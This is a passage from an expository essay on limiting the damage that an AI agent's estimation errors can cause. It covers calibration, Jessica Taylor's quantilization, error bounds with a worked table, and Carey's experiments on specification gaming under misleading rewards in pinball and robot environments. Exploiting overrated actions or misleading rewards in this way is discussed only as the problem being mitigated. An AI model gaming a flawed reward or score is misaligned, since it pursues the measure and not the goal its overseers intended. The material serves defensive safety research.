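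An agent could use the same method to correct calculation errors. It would take a sample of past decision problems, draw outcomes from the exact posterior using a slow algorithm, and adjust its fast approximation until the approximation's estimates were right on average for the actions the agent chose. Unlike loss-calibrated inference, which fits an approximation to one decision, this would cover a class of decisions.

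Rare errors can still go undetected. An estimate that is 50 too high in one case out of 10,000 adds only 0.005 to the average error, and a check of 1,000 cases would miss it about 90% of the time. A stronger search might then find an action overrated by the same amount in every case. The permitted error also grows with the size of the losses. With ε = 0.01, the permitted average error is about 100 for an action whose loss can reach 10,000.

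Errors about new actions can also go undetected if those actions lead to situations unlike those in the sample. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski makes a similar point about calibration. Calibration helps against regressional Goodhart failure, because a calibrated agent won't keep accepting estimates that have often proved too high. But extreme values it has rarely encountered remain a concern.

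### Drawing at random from the best actions

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting the search itself. Her method, *quantilization*, starts with a base distribution D over actions, such as the probability that a person would take each one. The agent ranks the actions by estimated value and draws one at random from the top fraction q of D. When q = 1, it samples from all of D, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer.

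Within the top fraction, the agent divides each action's base probability by q so that the total is one. No action's probability can therefore exceed D(a)/q. Writing Q for the resulting distribution,

E_Q|e(a)| = Σ Q(a)·|e(a)| ≤ Σ D(a)·|e(a)|/q = E_D|e(a)|/q.

If the average absolute error over the base distribution is 0.001, the average for a quantilizer with q = 0.01 is at most 0.1. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) expresses the same limit in terms of hidden costs. A quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01.

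The limit holds however extreme the errors are. In the first section's example, one estimate out of a million was 50 too high. If the base distribution gives all the actions equal probability, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks that overrated action at most once in 10,000 times, so its average overestimate is at most 0.005. Unlike the KL penalty discussed earlier, quantilization also protects against defective plans with enormous scores. If such a plan has a base probability of 10^−12, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 chooses it with a probability of at most 10^−10.

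In exchange, the agent gives up some of the value of searching. The table assumes that the estimated values of actions drawn from the base distribution follow a standard normal distribution and that the average absolute error is 0.001.

| Fraction q | Average estimated value | Largest average error | Guaranteed average exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.76 | 0.01 | 1.75 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 0.1 | 2.57 |
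| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 | 2.37 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 10 | −6.04 |

Searching harder raises the estimated value slowly, while the possible error grows in proportion to 1/q. The best guarantee here is about 2.7, at a q of about 0.003. If the average error were smaller, a smaller q would be safe. Demski finds this appealing because an agent that knows more about what is valuable can safely optimize more.

An agent can get similar protection by drawing n actions from the base distribution and taking the one with the highest estimate. An action can be chosen only if it is drawn, which has probability at most n·D(a), so the average absolute error is at most n times that of the base distribution. With 100 draws and standard normal estimates, the chosen action's estimate averages 2.51, slightly less than the 2.67 from quantilizing with q = 0.01. This bound gives a precise reason for an agent like Turner's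 to consider only a few plans, provided that its usual plans have small errors on average.

The bound uses the average *absolute* error because errors of +100 and −100 can cancel in an ordinary average over the base distribution, even though the top fraction may contain mainly the overestimated actions. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a version that uses the ordinary average, but it requires a limit on how far the score can underestimate an action. Without that limit, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee.

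Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments with misleading rewards. The base distributions came from recordings of people, including 380 games of video pinball. In all three environments, quantilizers did better on the real goal than agents trained to maximize the misleading reward. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 was also much better than agents that imitated the recordings at making a one-legged robot hop. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators in the other two environments, including pinball, where the theory gives a guarantee. But that guarantee assumes exact access to the base distribution, and the top 1% of 380 games is only about four games.

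These experiments tested errors in the reward, not in the calculation of a posterior mean. To use quantilization against calculation errors, the agent needs a base distribution over which its average error is known to be small. It could estimate that average by sampling actions from the base distribution and comparing their fast estimates with slow, accurate ones. But if one estimate in 50,000 is 50 too high, it adds 0.001 to the average error, and a random check would usually miss it.

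MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have extremely high or low expected utility. The limit on error weakens quickly if the agent quantilizes separately at each step. With q = 0.01, an action can be up to 100 times as likely at each step as under the base distribution, so a harmful sequence of ten actions can be up to 10^20 times as likely. To keep the limit at 100, the agent would have to quantilize once over whole plans, which requires a base distribution over plans.
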